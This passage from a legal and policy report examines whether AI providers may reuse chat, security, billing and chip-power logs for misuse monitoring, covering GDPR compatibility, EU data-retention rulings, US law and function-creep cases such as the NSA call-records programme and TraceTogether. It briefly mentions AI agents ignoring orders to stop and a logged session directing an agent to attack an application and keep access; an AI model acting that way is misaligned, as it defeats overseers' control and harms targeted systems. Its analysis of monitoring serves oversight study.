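| Link between the purposes | Close, because errors could disrupt the service customers paid for | Moderate, because the service comes with rules on use, but people save chats to reread them |
| Context of collection | Customers could expect their supplier to fix faults | Depends on what the provider told users beforehand |
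| Nature of the data | Nothing before the Court suggested it was sensitive | Often health, beliefs or legal disputes, and sometimes evidence of crime |
| Consequences for people | None apparent from the copying itself | A stranger reads the chat; the user may lose the account or face the police |
| Safeguards | No sign that they were missing, but the Hungarian court had to check | Possibly automatic screening, few reviewers, early deletion and appeals |

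The GDPR doesn't assign weights to the factors, and others may count too. According to the Court, they test whether there is a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the purposes and whether people could legitimately expect the new use. A provider that explained its monitoring when users signed up has a good case for searching for serious misuse such as ransomware. Its case is weaker if it introduces monitoring later and applies it to years of chats that users had already saved. It would have no case for searching those chats for users' political opinions.

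### Is there a legal basis?

Every use of personal data needs one of six legal bases, which include consent, performance of a contract, a legal obligation and "legitimate interests". According to the GDPR's preamble, a compatible new use needs no separate basis. In *Digi*, however, the Court of Justice of the EU repeated that any processing must satisfy one of the six, so a cautious company will make sure it can identify a basis for the new use.

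OpenAI's policy relies on legal obligation where a law requires the company to act against misuse, and otherwise on legitimate interests. To rely on legitimate interests, the company has to meet three conditions. The interest must be legitimate, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. Regulators set out these conditions most recently in *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from the European Data Protection Board.

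Preventing misuse easily meets the first condition, since the GDPR's preamble mentions fraud prevention and network security. Necessity is harder to show, and research can change whether a use counts as necessary. In Isak and Dressman's experiment, a yes/no list of attack components caught slightly more attacks than 20 stored messages did. A provider that keeps everyone's text to look for known attacks should therefore have to explain why a list wouldn't be enough. Balancing means considering innocent people as well as attackers. In the earlier worked example, the first monitor raised about 100,000 false alerts a day to find 99 harmful conversations, and a regulator would want to know what happened to the people whose conversations were wrongly flagged.

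The EDPB's guidelines concern data that companies collect from websites to train models, so they apply to logs only by analogy. They advise companies to consider synthetic data before collecting real data. But Alfano and colleagues found that real conversations are harder to classify than generated ones, which gives providers some reason to use real ones for misuse classifiers. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) has separate chapters on legal basis, the right to object and minimisation, but none on reusing operational logs, so providers still have to work out much of this themselves.

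Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of data about health, religion, political opinions and some other matters unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interests is not on the list. People tell chatbots about their depression and their faith, so a monitor that reads every message will process such data. A law written for the purpose could supply an exception. Without such a law, it is unclear whether a provider can lawfully screen all text.

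### Is each field necessary, and for how long?

Data minimisation applies to each field separately. To detect a stolen API key, a provider needs the key's identifier, the hour and volume of use, and the network address, but not the prompts or the name of the employee who usually works at that hour. A company that copies the whole log for convenience has collected more than its purpose requires, even if nobody looks at the extra fields.

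Digi clearly lost on storage. The Court held that a company may not keep a test database for longer than the tests and corrections take. Digi said it had forgotten to delete the copy, but the Court considered this irrelevant. According to Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the regulator had found that Digi kept the data for nearly 18 months without any purpose, and that the failure to delete it directly allowed the breach.

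Digi could lawfully keep the same customers' details in its main database for as long as their contracts required, but the copy had its own time limit because it had its own purpose. If a provider copies six months of sign-in records to investigate a network of resellers, it has to delete the copy when the investigation ends, even if the originals remain. A company has to be able to show why each retention period is necessary. Anthropic, for instance, would have to explain what it does with classifier scores in the five years after deleting the flagged text.

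The ePrivacy Directive, an EU law from 2002, sets a more precise rule for phone and internet companies. They must erase or anonymise traffic data, such as phone numbers and call times, once they no longer need it to carry the communication. They may keep what they need for billing, but only until the customer can no longer lawfully challenge the bill and the company can no longer pursue payment. If that period were one year, the company would then have to delete the call records, even if they might be useful to somebody else. Before that, only staff who handle billing, fraud detection and a few other listed tasks may use them.

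This rule probably doesn't cover a chatbot's billing records, because it applies to services that carry communications, and a chatbot user isn't communicating with another person. AI providers have only the GDPR's general standard of necessity. The phone rule would still be sensible for them to follow, since a token count kept for invoicing has no billing purpose once nobody can dispute the invoice.

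### When the state orders companies to keep records

Governments sometimes want records kept rather than deleted. In 2006 the EU required phone and internet companies to keep every customer's traffic and location data for six months to two years so that police could investigate serious crime. The data showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said.

The Court of Justice annulled that law in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) because it found the "mass, indiscriminate" retention disproportionate (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). The law covered people with no connection to any crime. It also did not properly limit officials' access or require a court or independent body to approve it. Sweden and the United Kingdom still had similar national laws. In *Tele2* (2016), the Court ruled that member states could not impose general retention to fight crime either,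 though they could order companies to keep data on targeted groups or places.

*La Quadrature du Net* (2020) kept this rule but added exceptions. An adviser to the Court of Justice of the EU (2021) wrote that the judgment "essentially endorsed" *Tele2*. The most important exception lets a government facing a serious, genuine threat to national security order general retention for a limited time, subject to independent review.

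That exception doesn't cover murder. Graham Dwyer, who received a life sentence for murder in Ireland in 2015, challenged the use of phone data against him, and the Court again rejected general retention for fighting serious crime, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of EU reaffirms prohibition of general and indiscriminate retention*. Later in 2022, in *SpaceNet*, the Court ruled against a German law even though it required companies to keep location data for only four weeks and other traffic data for ten.

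The 2024 *Hadopi* judgment was more permissive. Hadopi was a French authority that sent warnings to people suspected of sharing films and music illegally, and it needed internet companies to identify the people behind IP addresses. Agence Europe's *Court specifies certain requirements relating to storage methods and conditions of access* reports that states may require companies to keep everyone's IP addresses to combat criminal offences. The companies must store the addresses strictly apart from other data, so that nobody can combine them to work out details of someone's private life. If officials' repeated requests could still reveal such details, a court or independent body must approve the next request.

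| What the state orders | Is it lawful for communications data? | What this suggests for AI logs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime | No, even for a few weeks | A duty to keep everyone's chats would be harder to defend, because text reveals more |
| Keep everyone's data during a serious threat to national security | Yes, temporarily and with independent review | Possible in an emergency, but no basis for a permanent safety rule |
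| Keep data on particular people or places, chosen by objective criteria | Yes, for serious crime | Accounts with strong evidence of misuse would fit |
| Keep everyone's IP addresses | Yes, but for ordinary crime only with strict separation | Sign-in addresses could qualify if the provider really separates them from chats |
| Preserve existing data for an investigation | Yes, for serious crime and with judicial review | An order to freeze a suspect's logs would fit |

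The Court hasn't ruled on a duty to keep AI logs. But it annulled the 2006 directive for conflicting with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects private life and personal data whatever the technology, and it treats compulsory storage as an intrusion even if no official looks at the data. A government could argue that these cases don't apply to AI logs because the ePrivacy Directive covers communications between people, but that argument is weak given the Court's reliance on the Charter.

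The Court accepted that the 2006 directive did not destroy the essence of the right to privacy, partly because it excluded the content of communications. A rule that made providers keep all chats for 30 days would lack that defence because it would store content, including that of people under no suspicion. It would probably fail, and the German case suggests that shortening the period to two weeks wouldn't help much. The AI Act's logging duties are easier to defend because they cover particular high-risk systems and don't generally require the full text.

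These judgments limit what governments can order. When Anthropic chooses to keep 30 days of text for its strongest models, the GDPR's ordinary rules apply. A government that made such a policy compulsory would have to defend it under the stricter case law.

### Billing totals, security logs and power readings

The same questions give quite different answers for three records that overseers might want to reuse.

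| Question | Billing totals, to report large training runs | Security logs, to search for misuse | Chip power readings, to classify jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data? | Rarely, since the customers are companies | Yes: addresses, devices and hours of use | Only if linked to an individual customer |
| Who decides the purpose? | The cloud company, or lawmakers if they require reports | The AI provider for its own service; the employer for its staff's logs | The cloud company |
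| Original purpose | To charge for use | To protect accounts and systems | To keep hardware healthy |
| Compatible? | Probably | For attacks on the service, yes; for unrelated conduct, usually no | Probably, if customers know and the check is limited to large jobs |
| Likely legal basis | Legitimate interests today; legal obligation if a law requires reports | Legitimate interests | Legitimate interests |
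| Fields needed | Company, chip model, chip-hours and dates | Account code, address, time and volume | One result per large job |
| How long? | Until the regulator has checked the report | Weeks, or until an open case ends | Readings until the job is classified; the result until any dispute ends |

**Billing totals** are the easiest to reuse. A report that one company used 10,000 chips for 90 days contains almost no personal data, so the GDPR barely restricts it. The cloud company should still leave out the names of the engineers who started the jobs. The company can't yet rely on a legal obligation under the AI Act, because the developer has the duty to notify the Commission of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Until a law requires cloud companies to report, their confidentiality promises to customers are likely to be a bigger obstacle than data protection law.

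**Security logs** can be lawful to search for some purposes but not others. Searching for a key used from two continents at once serves the purpose for which the provider collected the logs. Searching for accounts that share a proxy with banned resellers is close to that purpose, but an innocent customer could lose their account by mistake, so the provider needs a person to check the match and a way for the customer to appeal. Article 22 also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they seriously affect someone, as an automatic ban on a freelancer's account might.

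The engineer's employer might want to search its security log for staff who consult an AI about leaving. The employer would then be using a log meant for detecting intruders to watch employees in a dispute with the company. No employee would expect this, and the consequences for them could be severe. The search would therefore fail the compatibility test, even if the log contained no prompts.

The question of necessity is clearest for **power readings**. If a cloud company records Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings once a second, it collects about 23 million numbers per chip in 30 days. A regulator who wants to know whether a job was training needs only one answer. The company could classify the job as it runs, keep the answer and delete the readings it no longer needs for maintenance. It could also leave out small customers, as Heim and colleagues suggest, which would remove nearly all individuals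 from the data.

### A dataset that relies on legitimate interest

*Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes a developer that takes a broad view of legitimate interests. The Spanish company Alias Robotics makes CAI, a free AI agent for security testing. Over 14 months, CAI sent the company 230,935 session logs containing about 26 million prompts, from 16,768 IP addresses. Collection is on by default, and users can turn it off.

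Mayoral-Vilches justifies this by CAI's legitimate interest in maintaining and improving security tools, and by the GDPR's safeguards for scientific research. The paper also describes users' data as a contribution in place of payment. Improving a program is a legitimate aim, and knowing which steps fail would help with it. But the developers designed CAI primarily to collect data and only secondarily as a tool for users, and they now offer the logs to partner organisations and selected customers for training other models. Someone who agreed to help fix bugs might not expect that. The research safeguards don't replace a legal basis, and supplying data to customers is hard to fit within what most people mean by research.

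Minimisation is a larger problem. The data included 1,059 sessions with at least one password, key or similar credential, and 1,758 with details such as internal server names. Alias Robotics removes fields that link a session to someone before delivering the data, but the paper recommends that recipients remove keys, email addresses and public IP addresses themselves. A company that knows its logs contain live credentials should remove them before sharing the logs.

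The balance of interests differs among the people whose data is in the logs. According to the paper, users paste secrets knowing that the software logs what they type, and accept this to stay competitive. The logs also contain login tokens that testers captured from other websites, which may belong to people who have never heard of CAI and could not have switched the collection off. The ePrivacy Directive may also require consent, since it generally forbids taking information from a user's device without consent unless this is strictly necessary for the service the user asked for. A legitimate interest can't replace that consent.

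The dataset shows why overseers want such records. Mayoral-Vilches reconstructs a session of about 90 minutes in which someone directed an agent to attack one application, mentioned stolen API keys and asked for ways to keep access "even after the engagement ends". The session came from telemetry that Alias Robotics had justified as a way to improve its software. Mayoral-Vilches also warns that logs at the big AI companies could do great damage if someone stole or repurposed them for political ends.

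### Proposed changes to the GDPR

Legitimate interests may soon become easier to rely on. In November 2025 the Commission proposed recognising the development and operation of AI as a legitimate interest, while keeping the balancing test, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes revisions to GDPR and other digital rules*. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that a May 2026 draft removed the provision. Member states restored a version of it in the position they agreed on October 21, 2026, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as a simplification.

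Sources disagree on how much protection would remain. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that companies could train AI on personal data under legitimate interests, and that people would keep a right to object. Max Schrems, founder of the campaign group noyb, calls the change a "digital expropriation" in noyb's *AI* (2026). He argues that companies' interests would generally override people's rights whenever companies used data "in the context of AI". The group considers the promised safeguards empty because they repeat existing duties.

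Training a misuse classifier on stored conversations would probably count as such a context. But the change would help a provider with only one of the questions. The provider would still have to show that the new purpose was compatible and that it needed each field for as long as it kept it, unless regulators or courts read the provision as broadly as noyb fears. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the member states' position. Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February. Negotiations can start only after that, so the present rules apply for now.

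### The United States

The United States has no general federal law that limits companies to using data for the purposes for which they collected it. A company can usually search its own logs unless it has promised not to, so contracts and privacy policies are much more important. If a company breaks such a promise, the Federal Trade Commission can treat the breach as deception. In 2022 Twitter paid $150 million after it targeted ads using phone numbers and email addresses that people had provided to secure their accounts.

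California comes closest to the European test. Under its rules, the test is whether a use is reasonably necessary and proportionate, and whether it fits what consumers would expect given their relationship with the business, the type of data and what the business told them. OpenAI's addendum for business customers reflects California's law. In it, OpenAI agrees to use their data only as necessary for the purposes in the contract, and not to combine it with data from other sources unless the law permits. The limit on combining data could restrict a provider that wants to compare many customers' accounts, although California gives service providers some room to detect security incidents and illegal activity.

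The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, mainly restricts what providers disclose to others. A company that offers communications or storage services to the public generally may not disclose the content of messages, or give customer records to the government, without legal process, consent or another exception, such as an emergency that threatens someone's life. The company may still examine its own stored records. Congress wrote the act with email and remote storage in mind, and it is unsettled how far the act covers chatbot conversations.

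Companies can also face legal action in the United States for keeping data too long. In 2024, after a hacker stole personal data from the software company Blackbaud, the Federal Trade Commission accused the company of unfairly keeping that data for years longer than it needed, much as Digi had done.

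## How monitoring systems in other fields gained new uses

The legal test is whether a new use of old records is compatible with the original use, but governments and companies have often started the new use before anyone applied that test. Police or intelligence agencies have obtained telephone bills, asylum seekers' fingerprints, electricity readings and data from a Covid app, all of which were originally collected for other purposes. People who worry about AI logs often cite these cases.

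### When a new use counts as creep

Hundreds of publications a year use the term "function creep", but nobody had analysed the idea itself until 2021. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as a change in a system's "proper activity" that transforms the system without people noticing and is therefore contestable.

*Change as a trace of dominant norms* (Kornweitz) gives the example of a company that installs a system to control who enters its grounds and later uses it to track attendance. Technically almost nothing changes, since the gates may already store the time of each entry. But the system was supposed to open gates for the right people, and judging employees' punctuality is a different kind of activity. The change is easy to miss because it looks like one more report from the same database. It is still contestable, since the employees might have objected if anyone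 had asked them.

Koops distinguishes creep from innovation by whether people acknowledge the change as one that needs discussion. If the company had announced its plan, debated it with staff and recorded the result, attendance tracking would not be creep in this sense, though it could still be a bad idea. Whether someone decided openly on a new use is a separate question from whether that use is justified, and the cases below differ on both.

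According to Kornweitz, Koops recommends regularly reviewing what a system does. If its use has drifted, the people responsible should argue that the change fits the system's purpose or take measures to make it more acceptable. Kornweitz thinks this underestimates the problem. In his view, such software is built to be repurposed, so creep is how it normally works, and whoever has power over the system decides what counts as its purpose.

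He also argues that a new use can do harm before it happens. The UN's World Food Programme kept a database of aid recipients, including their fingerprints or similar data, and announced a partnership with Palantir, a US data company with ties to intelligence agencies. Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying data to the Americans, although the World Food Programme said Palantir had no access to personal data. Koops's definition doesn't cover this case, because the system's activity never changed.

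### What the NSA collected from phone companies

Phone companies record the two numbers, date, time and length of each call. They use these records to bill customers and detect fraud, and US rules require them to keep toll billing records for at least 18 months. In October 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to collect such records in bulk. The public found out in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents to the press.

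The most detailed public account is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014). The Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counter-terrorism measures, had access to classified files. The report describes a programme in which some phone companies sent the NSA nearly all their new call records every day, mostly for calls within the United States. The NSA kept the records for five years. They contained no conversations, names or mobile phone locations, but the government could look up the name behind a number in a directory or obtain it by subpoena.

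Analysts could search the database only from a "seed", a number that one of 22 officials had reasonable grounds to associate with a terrorist organisation. Each search returned the seed's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and one further step. The Board's example assumes that every number leads to 75 new ones:

75 × 75 × 75 ≈ 422,000 numbers at the third step from a single seed.

In 2012 the secret court that supervised the programme allowed the NSA to run these searches automatically and put the results in a separate store. The Board estimated that, with about 300 seeds a year, the store would contain records involving more than 120 million numbers. This assumes that no two searches return the same number, so the real total was probably lower. Analysts could search the store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose without first suspecting the number they typed in, even though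 government lawyers had called the rule requiring suspicion the "cornerstone" of the programme's privacy protection.

### How every call became relevant

At first the programme relied on the president's authority alone. The phone companies became uneasy after newspapers exposed related surveillance in December 2005, and the government asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for an order compelling them to help. The court meets in secret and normally hears only the government's side.

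The government relied on a law about business records that had grown in steps. In 1998 Congress let the FBI obtain records from four kinds of business, such as phone companies and car rental firms, if specific facts suggested that the person in the records was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 of the Patriot Act removed both limits in 2001. In March 2006 Congress tightened the law a little by requiring records to be "relevant" to an authorised investigation. Two months later, the government told the court that the records of almost every call met this requirement. Its argument went as follows:

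1. Terrorists' calls are hidden somewhere among billions of others.
2. To find them, the NSA has to trace chains of contact, including calls made before anyone came under suspicion.
3. It can do this only if it already has the records in bulk.
4. All the records are therefore relevant to the investigation.

The court agreed in May 2006 in a ten-page order that gave no reasons. No judge on the court wrote an opinion explaining why the programme was lawful until August 2013, after the leak.

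Three of the Board's five members rejected the argument as circular, because if records are relevant whenever a mass search needs them, the word "relevant" excludes nothing. They also found that the records had no connection to a specific investigation when the NSA collected them, that the law allowed the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain records, and that another statute prohibited phone companies from sharing customer records in this way. The other two members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, considered the government's reading at least reasonable, and Cook pointed out that at least fifteen judges had authorised the programme. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York agreed with the majority that the law didn't permit the programme.

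This is function creep in Koops's sense. Congress debated the wording of the 2006 law in public while government lawyers secretly prepared to use it as the legal basis for the phone programme. Anyone who read the statute would have seen an ordinary power to request records for an investigation.

The court's rules also failed to control software the NSA had written before those rules existed. Since the programme's early years, this software had automatically compared incoming records with an "alert list" of numbers that interested analysts. By January 2009 the list contained nearly 18,000 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which had met the suspicion standard. The NSA's director told the court that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the agency's explanation "strains credulity", but he let the collection continue because the government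 insisted it was vital to national security. The Board found no evidence of deliberate abuse.

### Twelve success stories

After the leak, the intelligence agencies listed twelve cases in which the phone records had contributed to a success. The Board reviewed the classified files on each case and sorted the cases by how the records had helped. A case could fall into more than one category.

| What the phone records did | Cases out of twelve |
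|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no US connection | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects | 7 |
| Helped set priorities in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Identified an unknown suspect | 1, arguably |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Led to the discovery of a plot | 0 |
| Disrupted a plot | 0 |

The best-known case was a 2009 plan to bomb the New York subway. The NSA discovered it by intercepting emails to an Al Qaeda courier in Pakistan, and the FBI followed the main suspect from Colorado to New York. The phone records supplied one number the FBI didn't have, which belonged to an accomplice it already knew about.

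The only suspect the programme arguably identified was Basaaly Moalin of San Diego. In 2007 the NSA linked his number indirectly to a Somali number it was already tracking, and a jury later convicted him and three others of sending money to the militant group Al Shabaab. The FBI had previously investigated Moalin and closed the case, and his number was already linked to other open investigations. The Board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway. In 2020 another federal appeals court upheld the convictions but held that the bulk collection had been illegal.

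Supporters of the programme also argued that it could have prevented the September 11 attacks. In early 2000 Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the future hijackers, made calls from San Diego to an Al Qaeda safe house in Yemen. The NSA listened to the calls but didn't know where he was. The Board replied that the NSA knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked phone companies for records of calls to that number alone. The CIA knew that Mihdhar had a US visa but didn't tell the FBI.

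This comparison with a targeted request is the most useful part of the Board's method. A list of cases in which investigators used a database is weak evidence of its value, since investigators use whatever they have. The Board asked whether investigators could have got the same result by requesting one suspect's records, and it found no case in which the speed, breadth or five-year depth of the bulk collection had produced something they could not have got otherwise. An earlier review group appointed by President Obama had similarly found the programme "not essential to preventing attacks", according to the Cato Institute.

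Brand objected that a preventive programme resembles insurance, because its benefit may appear only when there is another large plot and analysts have hours instead of weeks. Past results can't refute this completely, because large plots are rare. But the records gave no warning of the subway plot or of two other attempted attacks, on an airliner and in Times Square. In the four urgent cases, the quick results didn't help stop an attack. Cook argued that the Board had undervalued the five cases in which the records ruled out a US connection, because a tool that clears people quickly can also spare them a longer investigation. That is a fair point, but clearing people this way requires the records of many innocent people.

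### A second programme, approved in public

In 2015 the USA Freedom Act replaced bulk collection with a narrower system. The phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could obtain call records up to two steps from a target only with a court order for that target. This time the change was made in public. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board noted in a 2020 review that Congress had passed the law after press coverage, a presidential review, the Board's own report and testimony from officials and interest groups, and that the new programme rested "unambiguously" on statute.

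The programme also produced little new information, despite costing at least $100 million over about three years. According to the 2020 review, the NSA based 15 intelligence reports on it, and only two of them gave the FBI information it didn't already have. The FBI looked into a person after one of these reports but took no further action, and it opened an investigation after the other.

The NSA still collected a large amount of data under the narrower rules. In 2018 it had 11 targets and received about 434 million call records, including duplicates, according to the intelligence agencies' annual statistics. That year it also began deleting every record it had received since 2015, because phone companies had sent some data it had no right to receive. It stopped using the programme in early 2019, and the legal authority lapsed in March 2020.

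In a statement attached to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's review, Board members Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc described the repeated errors and the difficulty of using company business records for intelligence work. The phone companies had designed these records for billing, and the NSA kept having problems when it used them for other purposes. Two other members, Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze, concluded that "the game is not worth the candle", but thought that a better-designed metadata programme with fewer legal restrictions might succeed. The 2020 figures can't settle that disagreement, because nobody has run such a programme.

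### Singapore's contact-tracing app

Singapore launched its TraceTogether app in March 2020. The app, or a small token people could carry instead, exchanged Bluetooth signals with nearby devices so that health officials could identify who had been near an infected person. In June, Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible, described the system as "purely for contact tracing, period", according to KASU's *Singapore Says COVID-19 Contact Tracing Data Can Be Requested By Police* (2021). By January 2021, 78% of the population was using it.

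The promise was wrong from the start, because Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code already let the police order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation, and no law exempted the app. The government acknowledged this in parliament on January 4, 2021 (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data Will Be Used*). The app's privacy statement changed the same day, according to the US broadcaster GPB. The next day, Balakrishnan (2021), in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, admitted that he had not thought of the code. Malay Mail (2021) reported that the police had by then used the data once, in a murder investigation.

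The engineers had been careful to design TraceTogether so that it didn't track location, stored its data in encrypted form on each person's device, and deleted it after 25 days. The police had to get the data from a particular person's phone or token, so searching the whole population was much harder than searching the NSA's database, but they could still demand an individual's phone. They could also use data from the national check-in system and from a tracing device made for migrant workers. CSIS's *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust* argues that migrant workers would be harmed most.

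Balakrishnan took full responsibility for the error but said it would be "unconscionable" to inhibit police work, according to TODAY's *TraceTogether data use* (2021). In February, Parliament limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime. This left police powers narrower than before, but much wider than people had been told when they installed the app.

### Asylum seekers' fingerprints

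The EU opened Eurodac in January 2003 to decide which country is responsible for an asylum claim. Member states fingerprint each asylum seeker and compare the prints with those in the database to see whether the person has applied elsewhere. The regulation that created Eurodac in 2000 allowed the data to be used only to decide which country was responsible.

Police forces wanted access to Eurodac, the EU's asylum fingerprint database, to fight terrorism and serious crime. The European Commission proposed allowing this in 2009 and again in 2012, and the EU's legislators approved it in 2013. Since July 2015, police have been able to search Eurodac in terrorism and serious crime cases if they have first checked other fingerprint databases and have reasonable grounds to think a search will help. A 2024 regulation, which applies from June 2026, lowers the minimum age for fingerprinting from 14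 to six, adds facial images and names, and makes the database a general tool for managing migration.

Nobody hid any of these steps, so they fit Koops's definition poorly. Still, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy regulator, objected in 2012 that the Commission had not shown why asylum seekers in particular should be subject to such searches. Suppose two people with no criminal record each leave a fingerprint at a crime scene, and one of them once applied for asylum. The police may be able to identify only the asylum applicant, because there is no comparable EU database of citizens' fingerprints. Asylum seekers also can't vote for the legislators who made this choice, so public debate offers them limited protection.

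### Electricity meters in two cities

An old electricity meter gives a monthly total. In Naperville, Illinois, the city's utility installed smart meters that record consumption every 15 minutes and kept the readings for up to three years. Readings this frequent can suggest when people are at home and which appliances they use.

A group of residents sued, and in 2018 a federal appeals court held that collecting the readings was a search under the US Constitution. It rejected the argument that people accept near-constant monitoring by choosing to have electricity at home. But it found the search reasonable, because the utility wanted to modernise the grid and wasn't looking for crimes. The city had also promised not to give the data to police without a warrant or court order. The court warned that its conclusion might change if the city collected readings more often or made them easier for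 police to obtain.

For about a decade, police looking for illegal indoor cannabis farms asked Sacramento's public utility to search whole zip codes for households that used unusually large amounts of electricity. The utility passed on more than 33,000 tips, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that brought a lawsuit with local residents in 2022. The group also reports that the threshold for suspicious use fell from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023. One plaintiff, who needs a lot of electricity because of a disability, said deputies came to his door and accused him of growing cannabis.

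California law let utilities disclose usage data for an ongoing investigation. In November 2025, a Sacramento court ruled that regular sweeps of entire zip codes, without any report of a crime, did not qualify as one. Much like the NSA, the utility had treated a search of everyone's data as an investigation of particular people.

| System | Original promise | New use | Trigger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
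| US phone records | Billing and fraud detection | Bulk searches for terrorist contacts | September 11 attacks | Courts found it unlawful; a narrower programme followed and lapsed |
| TraceTogether | Contact tracing only | Criminal investigations | A murder investigation, then a question in parliament | A law limiting police to serious crimes |
| Eurodac | Deciding who handles an asylum claim | Police searches, then migration control | Concern about terrorism and serious crime | Access approved by law and later widened |
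| Naperville meters | Billing and managing the grid | None established | None | The court allowed collection, with a warning about police access |
| Sacramento meters | Billing and managing the grid | Tips about heavy users | Illegal cannabis farms | The court ruled the sweeps unlawful after about a decade |

### The steps these cases share

A new use is possible only if someone has kept the data in a form that can be traced to a person. Phone numbers, fingerprints and home addresses can be traced this way even without a name. If the Sacramento utility had kept only neighbourhood totals, it could not have directed police to individual homes.

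Next, a serious case or threat makes the old limit look unreasonable. Few officials would want to tell a murder victim's family that investigators can't use helpful evidence because of a promise about an app. But once investigators have access, the threshold for using the data can fall. The Sacramento tips concerned cannabis, and households that would not have drawn attention in 2014 did in 2023.

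Access also cost little when an agency was deciding whether to use the data, because someone else had already paid to collect it. Running searches on it for years can be expensive, as it was in the $100 million programme, but by then the agency has staff and systems that depend on the data.

People often say the original limit was only a policy, which whoever made it could drop, but this fits TraceTogether better than the other cases. There, a minister's assurance gave way to an existing statute within a day. Eurodac's limit was in an EU regulation, which legislators changed. Statutes also restricted what phone companies and the Sacramento utility could disclose, but officials interpreted them so broadly that they no longer restricted much. In both cases it took years and a lawsuit or a leak before an independent court publicly corrected the interpretation. A legal limit therefore seems to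 help mainly when the people in the records, or someone acting for them, can find out about the new use and challenge it.

### How far the comparison reaches AI logs

AI logs meet the first condition, because providers usually store prompts with an account. The logs also nearly meet the condition on cost. The NSA's analysts could follow only phone numbers and call times, whereas a language model can search stored conversations by topic. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts showed that a company can screen that much text for one kind of event. A company could use the same method to look for people who discussed a strike, an abortion or an unpaid tax bill.

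The relevance argument also applies to AI monitoring. If a monitor compares each conversation with many others, its operator can claim to need all of them. Isak and Dressman's yes/no lists are a partial answer, because they work without stored text. The Board's question to the NSA would be a good one for any provider that wants to keep everything: how many real cases did you find that a targeted search or a smaller record would have missed?

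The comparison has weak points. Searching an abuse-monitoring log for ransomware fits the log's original purpose. Function creep would begin when the list of things to look for grew beyond what users knew about, much as the threshold fell in Sacramento. If logs are ordinarily deleted within 30 days, anyone who later wants to reuse them would also have far less to search than the NSA had with five years of records, although the police still wanted TraceTogether's data, which covered only 25 days. An AI company can also lose customers if it shares too much. Phone companies faced the same risk and still supplied their records for years, but they did so in secret, so customers could not react.

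The EU rulings against mandatory data retention would hinder a European copy of the NSA programme. Under those rulings, storing data is an intrusion even if nobody looks at it, whereas Cook stressed that humans had seen less than 0.0001% of people's information.

The biggest weakness of this evidence is that the cases, like those in other writing on function creep, were chosen because the systems had gained new uses. Among 1,000 databases that could attract a new use, a writer could easily find five striking examples whether 20 or 800 had acquired one. The examples cannot show whether the chance for any one database is 2% or 80%. Kornweitz's claim that function creep is normal has the same problem, since he also supports it with chosen examples.

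To estimate how often monitoring systems gain new uses, a researcher would have to list systems when they were new, without knowing what became of them, and follow them all for a decade or two. Some would have kept their original purpose. Nothing in the Naperville case showed that police had gained routine access to the meters, and Germany's law on lorry tolls bars police from using toll data. The researcher would still miss secret uses. For nearly twelve years, until June 2013, they would have wrongly classed phone billing records as having no mass intelligence use.

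The cases are better evidence of which safeguards can fail to prevent new uses than of how often new uses arise. A minister's promise, encryption on the device, a secret court and a badly enforced statute each failed at least once. Someone designing an AI log can learn from these failures without knowing how common they are.

### New uses that were worth having

A new use is not always a failure. Singapore's police could reasonably want contact data in a murder case, and Parliament decided, after a public argument, which crimes were serious enough to justify using it. EU legislators made a similar decision about Eurodac. Some people will think these decisions were wrong, but a society has to be able to change what a database is used for.

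Some new uses have also done clear good. In 2005 David Graham and colleagues showed that the painkiller Vioxx increased the risk of serious heart disease, using records that Kaiser Permanente, a US health insurer and hospital group, had kept to treat about 1.4 million patients. Kornweitz himself praises a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, which found that software for scoring patients' health risks rated Black patients healthier than equally sick white patients. This happened because the software used past spending to estimate need, and less money had been spent on Black patients.

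Both studies looked for harm done by a product, which is close to how AI safety overseers would like to use logs. Their findings were about a drug or a program, and the researchers didn't need to act against any patients. The phone programme, the Eurodac searches and the Sacramento tips all aimed to single out individuals. A study of how often AI agents ignore an order to stop would resemble the Vioxx study. It could use sessions with the names removed, and a mistake would result in a wrong percentage. A search for users who may be planning an attack would resemble the Sacramento tips, where a mistake sends an officer to someone's home.

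Brand also doubted that leaving phone records with the companies would protect privacy if the government had to order them to keep the records longer, because the data would then be available for many purposes besides national security. The Board's majority advised against a new retention duty too. A law requiring AI providers to store conversations for safety reasons would carry the same risk, since divorce lawyers, employers and police forces could ask for records that would otherwise no longer exist.

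## Court, police and commercial uses of AI conversation logs

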